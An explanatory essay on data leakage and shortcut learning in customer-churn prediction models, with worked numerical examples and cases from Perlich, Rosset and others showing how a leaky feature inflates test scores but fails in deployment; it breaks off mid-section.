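# Specification gaming in predictive models: how a leaky feature raises accuracy and defeats the business goal

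## How a churn model is built, scored and used

Customer churn is the loss of customers within a stated period. Phone operators, streaming services and other subscription businesses try to predict it so they can offer customers who are about to leave a discount or a better plan before they go. They usually use a churn model, which is a rule fitted to the records of past customers that uses the company's data about a customer to estimate the probability that the customer will leave.

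Such a model can do almost perfectly in testing and then be useless in deployment, when the company applies it to live customers. One common cause is a leaky feature, an input column with information about the outcome that nobody will legitimately have when the prediction is made. For example, a note that a customer phoned to cancel is closely correlated with cancellation, but a prediction made a month before the call can't use it. A model that scores well because of such a column looks like a simple case of specification gaming, behaviour that satisfies the stated objective without achieving the intended outcome. People disagree about whether that description is right and whether it helps anyone fix the model.

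### From customer records to a training table

A churn model is built from a log of events such as payments, logins and complaints. To turn the log into a training table with one row per customer, an analyst picks a past date, called the prediction date, and treats it as the present. The model must predict using only what the company knew by that date. Events before the prediction date become features, the input columns. Events in a fixed period after it, called the outcome window, determine the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. *Classification, Propensity, and Churn Models* (Mendoza, 2026), a textbook chapter about a fictional retailer, sets the prediction date at 31 December 2025 and takes features from the eighteen months before it and labels from the six months after.

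A churn model needs a definition of leaving. When a contract customer cancels, the database records the date. Other businesses have to infer churn from inactivity or a missed payment. *How Early Is Early Enough?* (Han, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) counts a subscriber to the music service KKBox as a churner if they don't renew within 30 days of their subscription expiring. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (Mismar, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built for a prepaid phone operator with tens of millions of subscribers, which counts a subscriber as a churner after 180 consecutive days without a top-up.

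In *A Rolling-Window Framework for Churn Prediction and Behavioral Driver Identification*, Mufti, Hammad and colleagues (2026) predicted churn at a car-wash booking service using 401,164 bookings by 101,765 customers. They summarised 30 days of each customer's behaviour in 40 features, including the number of bookings, the share the customer cancelled and the days since the last booking. The label was 1 if the customer had no qualifying activity in the next 30 days. They repeated this at later prediction dates, so one customer could supply several rows, and ended with 280,756 rows.

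Some companies leave a gap between the two windows because a retention campaign takes time. *Prediction Modeling and Analysis for Telecom Customer Churn in Two Months* (2019) describes a model for about 2.7 million customers of China Unicom in Guangdong. It uses data from one month to predict who will leave two months later, so the operator has the month in between to act.

The label exists only once the outcome window has closed, so every training table is built afterwards, from databases that have been updated since the prediction date. A query run today to check whether a customer has ever called to cancel returns today's answer, which may differ from the answer on the prediction date. Public churn datasets contain examples of this kind of leak. The Maven dataset, a teaching table about a fictional phone company, has two columns that give the customer's reason for leaving, and Polas (2026)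 removed both before fitting any models in *Tabular Foundation Models vs Tuned Gradient Boosting for Telecom Churn*. The KKBox release has a known leak through its expiry dates, so Han and colleagues rebuilt the labels from the transactions and admitted only records dated before the cutoff.

### Fitting and testing

Fitting a model means choosing the rule that best reproduces the labels in the training rows. With a single yes-or-no feature, this is just counting. If a third of the customers whose usage fell went on to leave, the model gives a score of one third to every customer whose usage falls.

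With more features, each combination of values has too few customers for counting to work, so the analyst needs a formula. Logistic regression, the simplest of the standard methods, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant to get a total z, and converts z into a probability of leaving, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure adjusts the weights to minimize the total penalty over all rows. The penalty is −log p for a customer who left and −log(1 − p) for one who stayed, so a confident wrong prediction adds a large penalty. Gradient boosting, the usual choice for tables of this kind, replaces the weighted sum with hundreds of small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error that the earlier ones left. Both methods use only the columns and the labels, so their calculations don't depend on when somebody filled in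 a column.

A flexible model can memorise its training rows, so analysts judge it on rows they held back. Thinking in Uncertainty's *Predicting customer churn*, a teaching example with 2,000 simulated customers, fits a model on 1,600 of them and tests it on the other 400. Polas splits the rows three ways, with 60% for fitting, 20% for adjusting the probabilities and choosing a baseline for comparison, and 20% for the reported results.

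Held-out rows usually come from the same table as the training rows, and so cover the same past period. Mismar and colleagues say that testing on such rows only shows that the model can "predict the past", and they then tested theirs on later months. Mufti and colleagues also tested their boosted-tree model on later data. It was right on 87.6% of the original test rows and, without refitting, stayed above 83% on the later data.

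### From a score to a retention offer

The model gives each customer a score, and the company must then decide how to act on it. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, from the documentation of the widely used Python library scikit-learn, compares these two steps to asking how likely rain is and asking whether to take an umbrella. A decision threshold connects the steps. The company treats customers who score above it as churners and leaves the rest alone. scikit-learn's default threshold is 0.5, and Mendoza complains that companies inherit this number from their software without ever deciding on it.

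There is rarely a good reason to set the threshold for making an offer at a churn probability of 0.5. Suppose, as in Thinking in Uncertainty, that an offer costs £50, that it persuades 30% of customers who would have left to stay, and that a customer who stays is worth another £1,200. The offer then breaks even at a churn probability of 50 / (0.30 × 1,200), or about 14%.

Many companies skip the threshold and work down a ranked list until the budget runs out. *Increasing loyalty using predictive modeling in Business-to-Business Telecommunication* (2015) describes a project that ranked business phone users from most to least likely to churn and sent its first campaign to 1,007 accounts. Some systems also choose the offer. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications* (2026) sets out a design in which a lookup table matches the features that contributed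 most to a customer's score with an action. If one of those features is a lack of technical support, the customer gets a free 60-day trial of it.

In either case, the model affects the business only through the list of people who get an offer. Polas therefore judges models by campaign profit. A further question is how much an offer changes a person's probability of staying, which marketers call its uplift.

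### Accuracy, precision, recall and AUC

A yes-or-no prediction has four possible outcomes: the model flags a churner, misses a churner, wrongly flags a stayer, or correctly does not flag a stayer. The common performance measures are different ratios of these four counts.

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. Precision is the share of flagged customers who leave, so low precision means many offers go to people who would have stayed anyway. Recall is the share of churners whom the model flags, so low recall means many customers leave without the company trying to keep them. Lowering the threshold flags more people, which raises recall or leaves it unchanged and usually lowers precision.

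Accuracy can be misleading when one outcome is rare. In an example from Google's machine-learning course, an event happens 1% of the time, so a model that always answers "no" is 99% accurate but useless. Churn is more common than that, but the problem remains. In the three datasets from real phone operators that Polas used, between 7.3% and 28.8% of customers left, so predicting that nobody leaves would have been 71% to 93% accurate. Mendoza applies the same check to a software vendor who advertises a churn model as "89 percent accurate". If 70% of customers stay, predicting that everyone stays is already 70% accurate, and a model that gains the other 19 points could still make the wrong mixture of errors.

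The last measure, AUC ("area under the curve"), needs no threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random churner above a random stayer, with a tie counting as half. According to Google, 1.0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Han and colleagues give an example of what careful models achieve. For KKBox subscribers who had reached a renewal decision after at least 180 days, a model using only profile and contract details had an AUC of 0.878, and adding 120 days of behaviour data raised it to 0.901.

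### Ten thousand subscribers

A hypothetical company has 10,000 subscribers, of whom 1,000 leave during one month. After the month ends, its analysts build a training table with the start of that month as the prediction date. One column, a flag named "cancellation call logged", is set for 950 of the 1,000 churners and for 90 subscribers who called but stayed.

A model that uses only this flag scores customers who have it at 91.3% (950 of 1,040) and everyone else at about 0.6% (50 of 8,960). It predicts that the 1,040 will churn and the rest will stay. This is correct for 950 churners and 8,910 stayers, giving 98.6% accuracy, 91.3% precision and 95% recall. Rows held out at random from the same table would give about the same figures, since the flag is just as informative there.

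When the company runs the model on the prediction date, none of the calls has happened yet, so the flag is empty for everyone. Every subscriber gets the score of 0.6%, and the model predicts that nobody will leave. Recall is zero, but accuracy is still 90% because 9,000 subscribers stay.

A second model uses only the feature "usage fell". Any fall in usage happens before the prediction date, so the column has the same value on that date as it does later. The model flags 1,500 subscribers, of whom 500 leave. Its accuracy is 85% because it wrongly flags the other 1,000 and misses 500 churners.

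| Model | Customers flagged | Churners caught | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation flag, on the finished table | 1,040 | 950 | 98.6% | 91.3% | 95% | 0.97 |
| Cancellation flag, on the prediction date | 0 | 0 | 90% | undefined | 0% | 0.50 |
| "Usage fell", on the prediction date | 1,500 | 500 | 85% | 33.3% | 50% | 0.69 |

The only useful model ranks last on accuracy. Its list of 1,500 subscribers includes 500 churners, compared with about 150 in a random list of the same size, yet its accuracy is five percentage points lower than that of a model that flags nobody. Compared with predicting that nobody leaves, each churner the model flags adds one correct answer and each stayer it flags removes one, so accuracy rises only if more than half of the flagged customers are churners. This model's precision is one third. A retention team might be very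 happy with that if offers are cheap and customers valuable, but accuracy gives a wasted offer and a lost customer the same weight.

The second model gives the 1,500 subscribers whose usage fell a score of 33.3% and the others 5.9%, so the company has to set the threshold between those scores to flag only those 1,500. At the software default of 50%, the model would flag nobody, and its accuracy would rise to 90%.

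AUC is a better measure than accuracy on the prediction date, when "usage fell" scores 0.69 and the cancellation flag scores 0.50. On the finished table, the cancellation flag scores much higher than "usage fell" on both AUC and accuracy. The example therefore has two separate problems. Accuracy understates the value of the "usage fell" model, and the leaky model scores very well on the finished table by any of these measures.

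The invented numbers don't exaggerate the first problem by much. In Thinking in Uncertainty's simulation, the boosted-tree model at a threshold of 0.5 catches 9 of the 57 churners in the test set and wrongly flags 15 stayers. Its accuracy is 84%, lower than the almost 86% it would have had by predicting that nobody leaves.

Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, found a larger effect in the best-known public churn table, an IBM sample of 7,043 customers of a fictional phone company. Published accuracies on this table run as high as 99%, compared with 73.5% for predicting that nobody leaves. Roy fitted ten standard kinds of model, keeping the test rows strictly separate, and their average accuracies ranged from 72.9% to 79.4%. Roy did not rerun the study that reported 99%, so the gap is a reason to suspect that result but doesn't establish what went wrong.

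Roy then varied one model's threshold on a test set of 1,409 customers, counting a cost of $50 for each customer contacted and 24 months of bills for each churner missed. The accuracies below are calculated from Roy's precision and recall.

| Threshold | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 51% | 65% | 80% | $311,496 |
| 0.38 | 68% | 58% | 79% | $213,283 |
| 0.04 | 99% | 35% | 52% | $59,300 |

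The cheapest setting is the least accurate, with an accuracy more than 20 points below that of predicting that nobody leaves. The size of the saving is uncertain because Roy's costs assume that every churner who gets an offer stays, which favours a low threshold. At $50 each, offers to all 1,409 customers would have cost $70,450, not much more than the best result in the table. The accuracy ranking doesn't depend on these cost assumptions.

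### Four accounts of the failure

People who agree on the numbers in the 10,000-subscriber example still disagree about what went wrong. Some blame the data, because the analysts included a column that nobody could have filled in on the prediction date. In their view, a correctly built table would have produced a sound model. Others blame how models learn. Fitting favours whatever predicts best in the training rows, and a leaky feature is one of many shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training and test data but fail in deployment. Still others blame the measure of success, because the company wanted to keep customers but rewarded correct predictions. In the specification-gaming account, the model met the stated objective, a high test score, in a way that defeated the purpose behind it.

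These accounts imply different answers to three questions. The first is whether ordinary testing reveals the leak before the model is used on live customers. The second is whether removing the leaky feature, or limiting its influence, produces a sound model or one that relies on a proxy, another feature with much of the same information. The third is whether an accurate model without any leak helps the business keep more customers.

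## The view that the fault lies in the data

People who call a leak a data error can point out that nothing else in the 10,000-subscriber example went wrong. The model fit the finished table correctly, and any competent fitting method would have found the same pattern. Choosing another of the usual measures would not have helped, since the cancellation flag beat "usage fell" on all of them. A table built before the cancellation column was filled in would have prevented the problem, because no method can use an empty column.

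The standard statement of this view is *Leakage in data mining* (2012), by Kaufman, Rosset, Perlich and Stitelman. The first three had presented an earlier version at a conference in 2011. Perlich and Rosset had won data-mining competitions partly by finding leaks that the organisers had left in the data, and several of the best-known cases come from them. In an interview for the Data Skeptic podcast episode *Predictive Models on Random Data*, Perlich says that a leaky model has correctly learned something predictive about its data set. But the pattern comes from the way somebody assembled the data, not from the process the model is supposed to capture.

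### What makes information legitimate

*Leakage in data mining* defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". The target is what the model predicts, here whether a customer leaves. The definition depends mainly on what counts as "legitimately" available.

Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, give a condition that they say guarantees a training table is free of leakage when a model predicts the future. The model predicts at time t from a set of features x, and the outcome y is settled later, at t + Δt. The condition is that, in every row, the values in x are those observed by time t and no later update has affected them. Updates matter because a column can describe an earlier period and still contain later knowledge. If a company recalculates everyone's "customer value in May" in July,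 the May figures may reflect who left in June.

Past labels need their own rule when they are used as features. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for predictions about changing networks, gives each label two times. The query time is the moment the prediction is for, and the availability time is the earliest moment by which everything the label summarises has happened. A past label may be used as a feature only if its availability time is no later than the new query time. In churn prediction, the wait can be long. If analysts at Mismar and colleagues' prepaid operator wanted a feature for how many of a subscriber's friends had churned by 1 June, they could count only friends who had completed 180 days without a top-up by then, even if others had stopped topping up in January.

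Information can be legitimate without causing the outcome. Rosset and colleagues accept any association that is legitimately useful for prediction. Falling usage, for example, may not cause customers to leave, but it is legitimate because the company can see it in time to use it in a prediction.

Whether a feature is legitimate also depends on what the model is for. Suppose the company in the example ran a second model every night to decide which customers its retention team should phone the next morning. A cancellation call logged that afternoon would be a legitimate feature, and probably the best one available. The same column is illegitimate in a forecast made at the start of the month. So nobody can draw up a general list of forbidden columns. Analysts can judge a column only after they settle when the model will run and what the company will do with its scores.

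### How leaks enter a table

The simplest leak is a field filled in after the outcome, such as the two reason-for-leaving columns that Polas removed from the Maven dataset. Customers who stayed have no reason for leaving, so a model could predict who left from whether those columns contain anything, regardless of the reason given.

Those columns' names revealed the leak, but a leaky column's name doesn't always do so. Elder Research's *It is a Mistake to Accept Leaks from the Future* describes a project to find members of an auto club who might buy insurance. One code appeared only in the records of people who had bought it, and a long inquiry found that the code recorded the type of insurance cancellation. Only buyers can cancel, and about a quarter of them did so each year. A field that appears at the same moment as the outcome causes the same problem. mathbabe's *Columbia Data Science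 course, week 12* (2012), notes on a lecture by Perlich, describes a competition to identify big spenders at Amazon in which a winning model relied on free shipping. Customers got free shipping because they had placed a large order.

Summaries without timestamps are harder to judge, because some of the information in them may be legitimate. Perlich told Data Skeptic that customer databases often store one total per person and category, with no dates. If a subscriber who left in June has three complaints on record, the total doesn't show whether they came in March or in the week the subscriber left. Research on student dropout, the university equivalent of churn, has a similar weakness. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) reports that many published models use information from after the supposed prediction point, such as later grades, and that studies often don't state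 the cutoff date explicitly.

A data source available only in its current state can also leak information from after the prediction date. Rosset and colleagues built a model that used each company's dealings with IBM up to a fixed date, such as the end of 2006, to predict whether it would buy IBM products over the following year. They later added text from the companies' websites, but could get only the versions online at the time of the later work. Mentions of Websphere, an IBM product, strongly predicted that a company would buy it, probably because companies had bought it first and mentioned it on their sites afterwards. The team deleted the obvious words by hand and admitted that subtler leaks might remain.

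#### Records that exist because of the outcome

Sometimes the leak comes from the choice of rows rather than from any column. Perlich's example is an online retailer (Amazon, according to the Data Skeptic interview) that wanted to know which customers to target with jewellery. The analysts labelled everyone who had bought jewellery as positive and everyone else as negative. They removed jewellery purchases from the features and predicted the label from spending in all the other categories. The model ranked customers who had spent nothing in any other category as the best prospects.

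The retailer had records only of people who had bought something, so anyone in the table with no purchases other than jewellery must have bought jewellery. The rule that such people buy jewellery was true of those rows but useless for marketing, because a person who has never bought anything isn't in the database and a person who has bought only jewellery has already bought it. Perlich's remedy is to use everything a customer has bought up to today to predict how likely they are to buy jewellery in the next quarter. A customer whose first purchase comes after today then has no row, so the rule disappears.

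Churn tables can have a milder form of this fault. The Maven dataset includes customers with the status "Joined", whose outcome nobody has observed yet, and Polas left them out. Counting them as customers who stayed would have made the newest customers look unusually loyal.

#### Identifiers that show where a row came from

The best-documented case comes from a 2008 Siemens competition to detect breast cancer in mammograms. *Breast Cancer Identification* (Perlich, Melville and colleagues, 2008), the winning team's paper, describes training data on 1,712 patients, of whom 118 had cancer. Siemens' software had marked suspicious spots on the images and described each by 117 numbers whose meaning the organisers didn't explain. Each patient also had an identification number, which should have had nothing to do with cancer. The team plotted this number against the outcomes and found that the patients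 fell into four groups.

| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The pattern also held in the test data, so the team used it. One task was to rank the suspicious spots. Adding the patient's group to a simple model raised its score from 0.0834 to 0.0882, on a measure with a maximum of 0.1. The other task was to list as many healthy patients as possible, and a single patient with cancer disqualified the whole list. Without the patient number, the team's models typically included a patient with cancer within about the first 200 patients, but with it they reached around 1,100 before doing so.

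The team guessed that Siemens had combined data from different institutions, perhaps a screening centre where few patients had cancer and a treatment centre where many did. The organisers later said they had mixed data from different time periods to get more cancer cases. On either account, the patient number showed which batch a patient came from, and the batches had very different cancer rates.

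Removing the patient number would not have fixed this dataset. Perlich and colleagues tested whether the 117 image features could identify the batch without it. They used only benign spots, because malignant ones were more common in some batches. A logistic regression identified the group with the lowest patient numbers with an AUC of 0.865 and the group with the highest with an AUC of 0.75, so the images also differed between batches. The team suggested that the machines might have produced slightly different average grey levels, but did not test this. In her interview, Perlich presents it as the established cause. The team concluded that all the entrants had probably benefited from the leak without knowing it, and that all the reported scores were likely to be higher than the models would achieve on a new population.

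In churn data, the month can act like the patient number. *EventGPT* (2026) describes a model trained on the transaction histories of bank customers. The records stop on 31 December 2022, so no customer has a transaction in January 2023, and 99.1% of that month's rows are labelled as churn, compared with 12.7% to 20.4% in the other months. A model that can infer the month, for instance from the time since a customer's first transaction, can score the January rows correctly without using anything about the customer's behaviour. January accounted for 20,032 of the 55,920 churn cases in the test data.

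Two ways of cutting the histories into training windows scored 0.910 and 0.830 with January included, and both scored 0.93 without it. One method's apparent advantage came entirely from a bad month of data, as people who blame the data would expect. But these scores come from held-out historical rows, so they don't show how the model would do on the bank's live customers.

#### Test rows that influence the fitting

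A table can have legitimate features and still give a misleading score if the test rows affect how the model is fitted. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) calls this test-to-train leakage and gives an example of a set of brain scans that includes twins. If one twin is in the training rows and the other in the test rows, the model is tested on a scan much like one it was fitted to.

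Churn tables can also contain duplicate or similar rows. When analysts repeat the same table at several prediction dates, as Mufti and colleagues did for the car-wash service, one customer can supply several similar rows, and a random split would put some in the training set and others in the test set. Polas searched the Iranian operator's data for exact duplicates and removed 314 rows, 10% of the total. A check that kept the duplicates led to the same conclusions.

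Preparing the data before splitting it can have the same effect. Sasse and colleagues cite a study that reported 91% accuracy in predicting suicidality in young people from brain scans. The journal retracted it because the method of choosing features was prone to leakage. In churn work, a likely place for this mistake is oversampling, which better balances the two outcomes by blending the records of real churners to create artificial ones. If analysts do this before the split, some artificial training rows are blended from the records of test customers. Roy notes that oversampling is common in published work on the IBM table and that the study with 99% accuracy used a form of it. That isn't evidence that its analysts oversampled before splitting the data.

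With test-to-train leakage, unlike with the cancellation flag, the features are still available on the prediction date, so the model may work reasonably well in deployment, though not as well as it did on the test set.

### Rebuilding the table as of the prediction date

*Leakage in data mining* proposes a disciplined way of managing data, followed by a "learn-predict separation", which means fitting the model only on information that would also be legitimate to use when it has to predict. The company therefore needs to know the date of every piece of information, and often both the date something happened and the date the database received it.

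Suppose that the month in the 10,000-subscriber example is June and that the prediction date is the first moment of 1 June. The analysts build the table in July. One of the subscribers who left has this history:

| Event | Happened | Entered in the database | Usable on 1 June? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage falls | 10 May | 11 May | Yes |
| Complaint about a bill | 30 May | 2 June | No |
| Cancellation call | 14 June | 14 June | No |
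| Account closes | 20 June | 20 June | No, but it sets the label |

The complaint is easy to misclassify because it happened before the prediction date, but nobody had entered it yet, so a model running on 1 June could not have used it.

*When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026) predicts how students will do from their activity on a course website, and the procedure it describes applies directly to this case.

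1. Fix the prediction date before looking at any columns.
2. Cut every source at that date separately. The analysts drop everything after 1 June from the call log, the billing records and the usage data.
3. Only then join the sources and calculate totals. If the analysts first counted each customer's calls over the whole log and cut the result afterwards, the June calls would already be in the count and no filter could take them out.
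4. For each customer and group of features, record the latest timestamp among all the records used. If any is later than 1 June, stop the run.
5. Leave out any field whose timestamps can't show that it was available, or state openly the assumption that it was.
6. Fit any learned preparation step, such as a rule for filling in missing values, on the training rows alone.

The labels come from June events, which the analysts keep out of the features. When dates have no time of day, records from the cutoff day need care. Han and colleagues based their predictions on the first N days after a subscriber's first transaction. They used only records from fewer than N days after that transaction, which excluded the cutoff day.

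In the rebuilt table, the cancellation flag never varies, so it can't separate churners from stayers. Only the "usage fell" model remains, with an AUC of 0.69 instead of 0.97.

Perlich recommends starting again from raw data, although repairing the finished table would be quicker. The notes by mathbabe record Perlich's warning that "removing columns asks for trouble" and that removing rows can cause trouble too. For example, another 2008 competition asked entrants to identify hospital records of patients with pneumonia. Each record could hold up to four diagnosis codes, and the organisers deleted the pneumonia code wherever it appeared. Rosset and colleagues explain that if a record was marked as concerning a medical condition but had no codes left, the organisers must have deleted its pneumonia code. Rosset's team estimated that this trace alone would give an AUC of 0.84, and the runner-up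 scored 0.83.

Advocates of rebuilding acknowledge that it has practical limits. Rosset and colleagues say that the time condition is often hard to meet in databases that companies constantly update. If a phone company overwrites a customer's plan whenever it changes, July's database no longer shows the customer's plan on 1 June. One check is not enough either. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (2026), a study of electricity market data, found that a rule for selecting data could be free of leaks in one season and leaky in another, and could switch when the clocks changed or a supplier altered its processing. It recommends auditing old data from timestamps and recording new data as they arrive. A subscription company could do the latter by saving a dated copy of its customer table every month, which would give it twelve tables after a year that need no reconstruction.

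### Cases that a date doesn't settle

Timestamps can separate complaint calls that warn of a cancellation from those that are part of one. One subscriber complains about a bill on 20 May, doesn't like the answer and leaves on 18 June. Another calls to complain on 18 June and cancels during the call. A table limited to data from before 1 June keeps the first call and drops the second, which is what the analysts want.

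Suppose a subscriber calls on 30 May to complain and give notice, and the account closes on 18 June when the notice period ends. If the call reached the database that day, it passes the time test. The call is an excellent feature for forecasting June's revenue. But if the company wants to choose whom to offer a discount, the feature mostly identifies people who have already decided to leave, and the model's test score counts correct predictions that came too late to help. The analysts could date churn from the notice instead of the closure, or leave a gap between the features and the outcome, as the China Unicom model did. For either change, they need to know what the prediction is for, since the timestamp is the same for both uses.

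Identifiers raise a similar question. Rosset and colleagues argue that using the patient number would have been legitimate if it had grouped patients by, say, regions with different cancer rates, though a region column would have been better. It would be a leak if patients ended up in a group because they had cancer, which seems to be what happened. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024), a review of leakage, uses the same criterion and concedes that the answer isn't always clear. By this standard, a model can use a customer number that reflects the shop where someone signed up, but not one that changed when the retention team took over the account.

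Some features overlap with the label's definition. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023) separates these "defining features" from leaks. Doctors may legitimately diagnose an illness from the measurements that define it, but if a model's labels are calculated from those measurements and it also gets them as inputs, it may only relearn the definition. If a prepaid operator that uses the 180-day rule wants to predict churn over the next 30 days, only customers who have already gone at least 150 days without a top-up can reach 180 in that time. "Days since last top-up" is available on the prediction date, so it isn't a leak by the time test, but much of the accuracy the model gains from it would come from the arithmetic of the 180-day rule.

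The analyst's own knowledge is also hard to date. DSSG's *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage* (2020), a list for practitioners, calls the use of domain knowledge a grey area, because that knowledge helps people build better systems but sometimes doesn't hold in the future. Analysts can cut off the call log at 1 June, but if they choose features in July, they already know how June went.

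These cases don't refute the view that the fault lies in the data, but they show that applying it takes more judgment than the six steps suggest. Someone has to decide what the model is for before "legitimate" has a definite meaning.

Once that is decided, the view makes a testable prediction. If the company rebuilds the table as of the prediction date, without changing the fitting method or the measure of success, the problem should end. The test score will drop, as it does in the example, but should then stay about the same when the company scores live customers. If the model still did much worse in deployment, that would count against the view, unless someone could find another fault in the data. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* claims less for its own procedure, which "does not by itself solve every possible form of deployment mismatch".

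## The view that the fault lies in how models learn

Rebuilding the table removes the leaky column but leaves the fitting procedure unchanged, and that procedure can't distinguish a pattern that will hold next month from one that won't. People who blame the learning method therefore expect the next model to depend on some other pattern that works in the table but fails in use.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Most of their cases involve neural networks, models made of layers of simple units whose weights are adjusted during training. One network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differed between hospitals. The patient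 number in the Siemens mammogram data worked in much the same way.

In a smaller demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures arranged the same way but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned their positions. Position and shape fitted the training pictures equally well, and the researchers concede that no network could have inferred from those pictures which rule people wanted.

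### Strong features and easy ones

A feature's influence on a model depends partly on how well it predicts and partly on how easily the fitting procedure can use it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these predictivity and availability. They generated data with two hidden signals, a core signal and a shortcut. The core signal indicated the right class 90% of the time. The shortcut was usually less reliable but had larger numerical values, which made it easier to pick up. When the shortcut was 85% reliable and 64 times larger in scale, networks relied on it more than the best possible classifier would, and deeper networks did so more strongly. Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, showed little of this bias.

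Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, changes the weights in response to the errors that remain. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) argues that once one feature classifies a row correctly, that row contributes little further correction, so the network may never learn the other features in it. Stronger predictors are also easier to learn, to some extent. In the experiments of *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut became more available to the network as its correlation with the true label rose.

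The model relies on the cancellation flag more than on "usage fell" because the flag predicts far better. Both are yes-or-no columns, so the flag is no easier to use.

### A formal definition

Researchers don't agree on what counts as a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three definitions: a feature that works on familiar data but fails when the data change, a feature whose link to the label isn't causal, and a feature that tiny changes to the input can disrupt. The second works poorly for predicting churn, because it would count falling usage as a shortcut if the fall doesn't itself cause customers to leave.

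Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give an exact version of the first. They divide a model's inputs into a core part and a spurious part, which must meet two conditions:

- In training, the spurious part still carries information about the label when the core part is already known.
- In deployment, it carries no such information.

Shortcut learning is then a model's reliance on the spurious part. Their example is a model that predicts which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a given problem. Both algorithms only check which candidate solutions are better, so stretching the scale of the values doesn't affect how they behave, but it does change many of the features the model uses. The model explained 85% of the variation in the outcome on the original test problems (an R² of 0.85), but its R² was 0.23 on stretched versions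 of them. A model limited to features that stretching doesn't affect had an R² of 0.45 on both.

This definition, like that of leakage, depends on what the model is for. The cancellation flag is spurious in a forecast made at the start of the month, but not in the nightly model that chooses whom to phone, because there it does not meet the second condition.

### Both features in one model

Suppose the company fits a model to the finished table with both columns, the flag and "usage fell". The earlier figures don't determine how the two overlap, so assume they are independent given the outcome. This means that churners who called are as likely to have had falling usage as churners who didn't, and the same is true of stayers. The 10,000 subscribers then divide as follows.

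| Cancellation call logged | Usage fell | Churners | Stayers | Churn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 475 | 10 | 97.9% |
| Yes | No | 475 | 80 | 85.6% |
| No | Yes | 25 | 990 | 2.5% |
| No | No | 25 | 7,920 | 0.3% |

The flag meets both of Tanaka and colleagues' conditions. Among customers whose usage fell, the churn rate is 97.9% for one value of the flag and 2.5% for the other, and on the prediction date the flag has the same value for every customer. The model's AUC on the finished table is 0.98, slightly above the 0.97 for the flag alone.

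Only the bottom two rows of the table apply in deployment. Bayes' rule explains their scores by multiplying the overall odds of leaving (1,000 to 9,000, or 1/9) by one ratio for each feature. Each ratio is the share of churners with the customer's value for that feature divided by the share of stayers with it.

- The flag is empty for 5% of churners and 99% of stayers, a ratio of 0.0505.
- Usage fell for 50% of churners and 11.1% of stayers, a ratio of 4.5.
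- Usage held steady for 50% of churners and 88.9% of stayers, a ratio of 0.5625.

For a customer with an empty flag and falling usage, the odds are 1/9 × 0.0505 × 4.5 = 0.0253, which is a probability of 2.5%. For a customer with an empty flag and steady usage, they are 1/9 × 0.0505 × 0.5625 = 0.0032, or 0.3%.

The true rates in deployment are 33.3% and 5.9%. An empty flag in the finished table is strong evidence that a subscriber stayed, but on the prediction date it is no evidence, so the factor of 0.0505 shouldn't be applied. It makes both odds about 20 times too low. Over all 10,000 subscribers, the scores add up to about 64 expected churners instead of 1,000.

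The model still ranks customers whose usage fell above the rest. Its AUC in deployment is 0.69, the same as for "usage fell" alone, and a company that works down the list until its budget runs out would lose nothing. A company that uses a threshold would get the wrong list at any threshold between 0.3% and 33.3%. From 0.3% to 5.9%, all 10,000 customers should get an offer, but the model selects either the 1,500 whose usage fell or nobody. From 5.9% to 33.3%, which includes the 14% break-even point from the earlier example, those 1,500 should get an offer, but the model selects nobody. The model is right only below 0.3%, where everyone should get an offer, and above 33.3%, where no one should.

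Logistic regression would give exactly these scores. Its total z is the logarithm of the odds, so multiplying the odds by a ratio adds a constant to z. A fall in usage adds log(4.5 / 0.5625), or about 2.08, and would add the same amount without the flag in the table. The model has therefore learned the full effect of falling usage, and the leak has only shifted every score down. Adding 2.99 to each z would correct the probabilities, but someone would have to know that the correction was needed.

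This depends on the independence assumption, under which 25 of the 50 churners who never called had falling usage. Suppose instead that most customers whose usage fell had been thinking about leaving and phoned to cancel, while those who never called were regular users whose payment card expired. If fewer than 6 of the 50 had falling usage, a model that scores each combination separately would wrongly rank the customers with steady usage as riskier.

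### A tree that stops at the flag

A decision tree sorts customers by asking one yes-or-no question after another. The standard methods for building a tree are greedy, meaning they pick whichever question helps most immediately and never reconsider it. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that keeps trees small by adding a question only if the gain in accuracy exceeds a fixed penalty.

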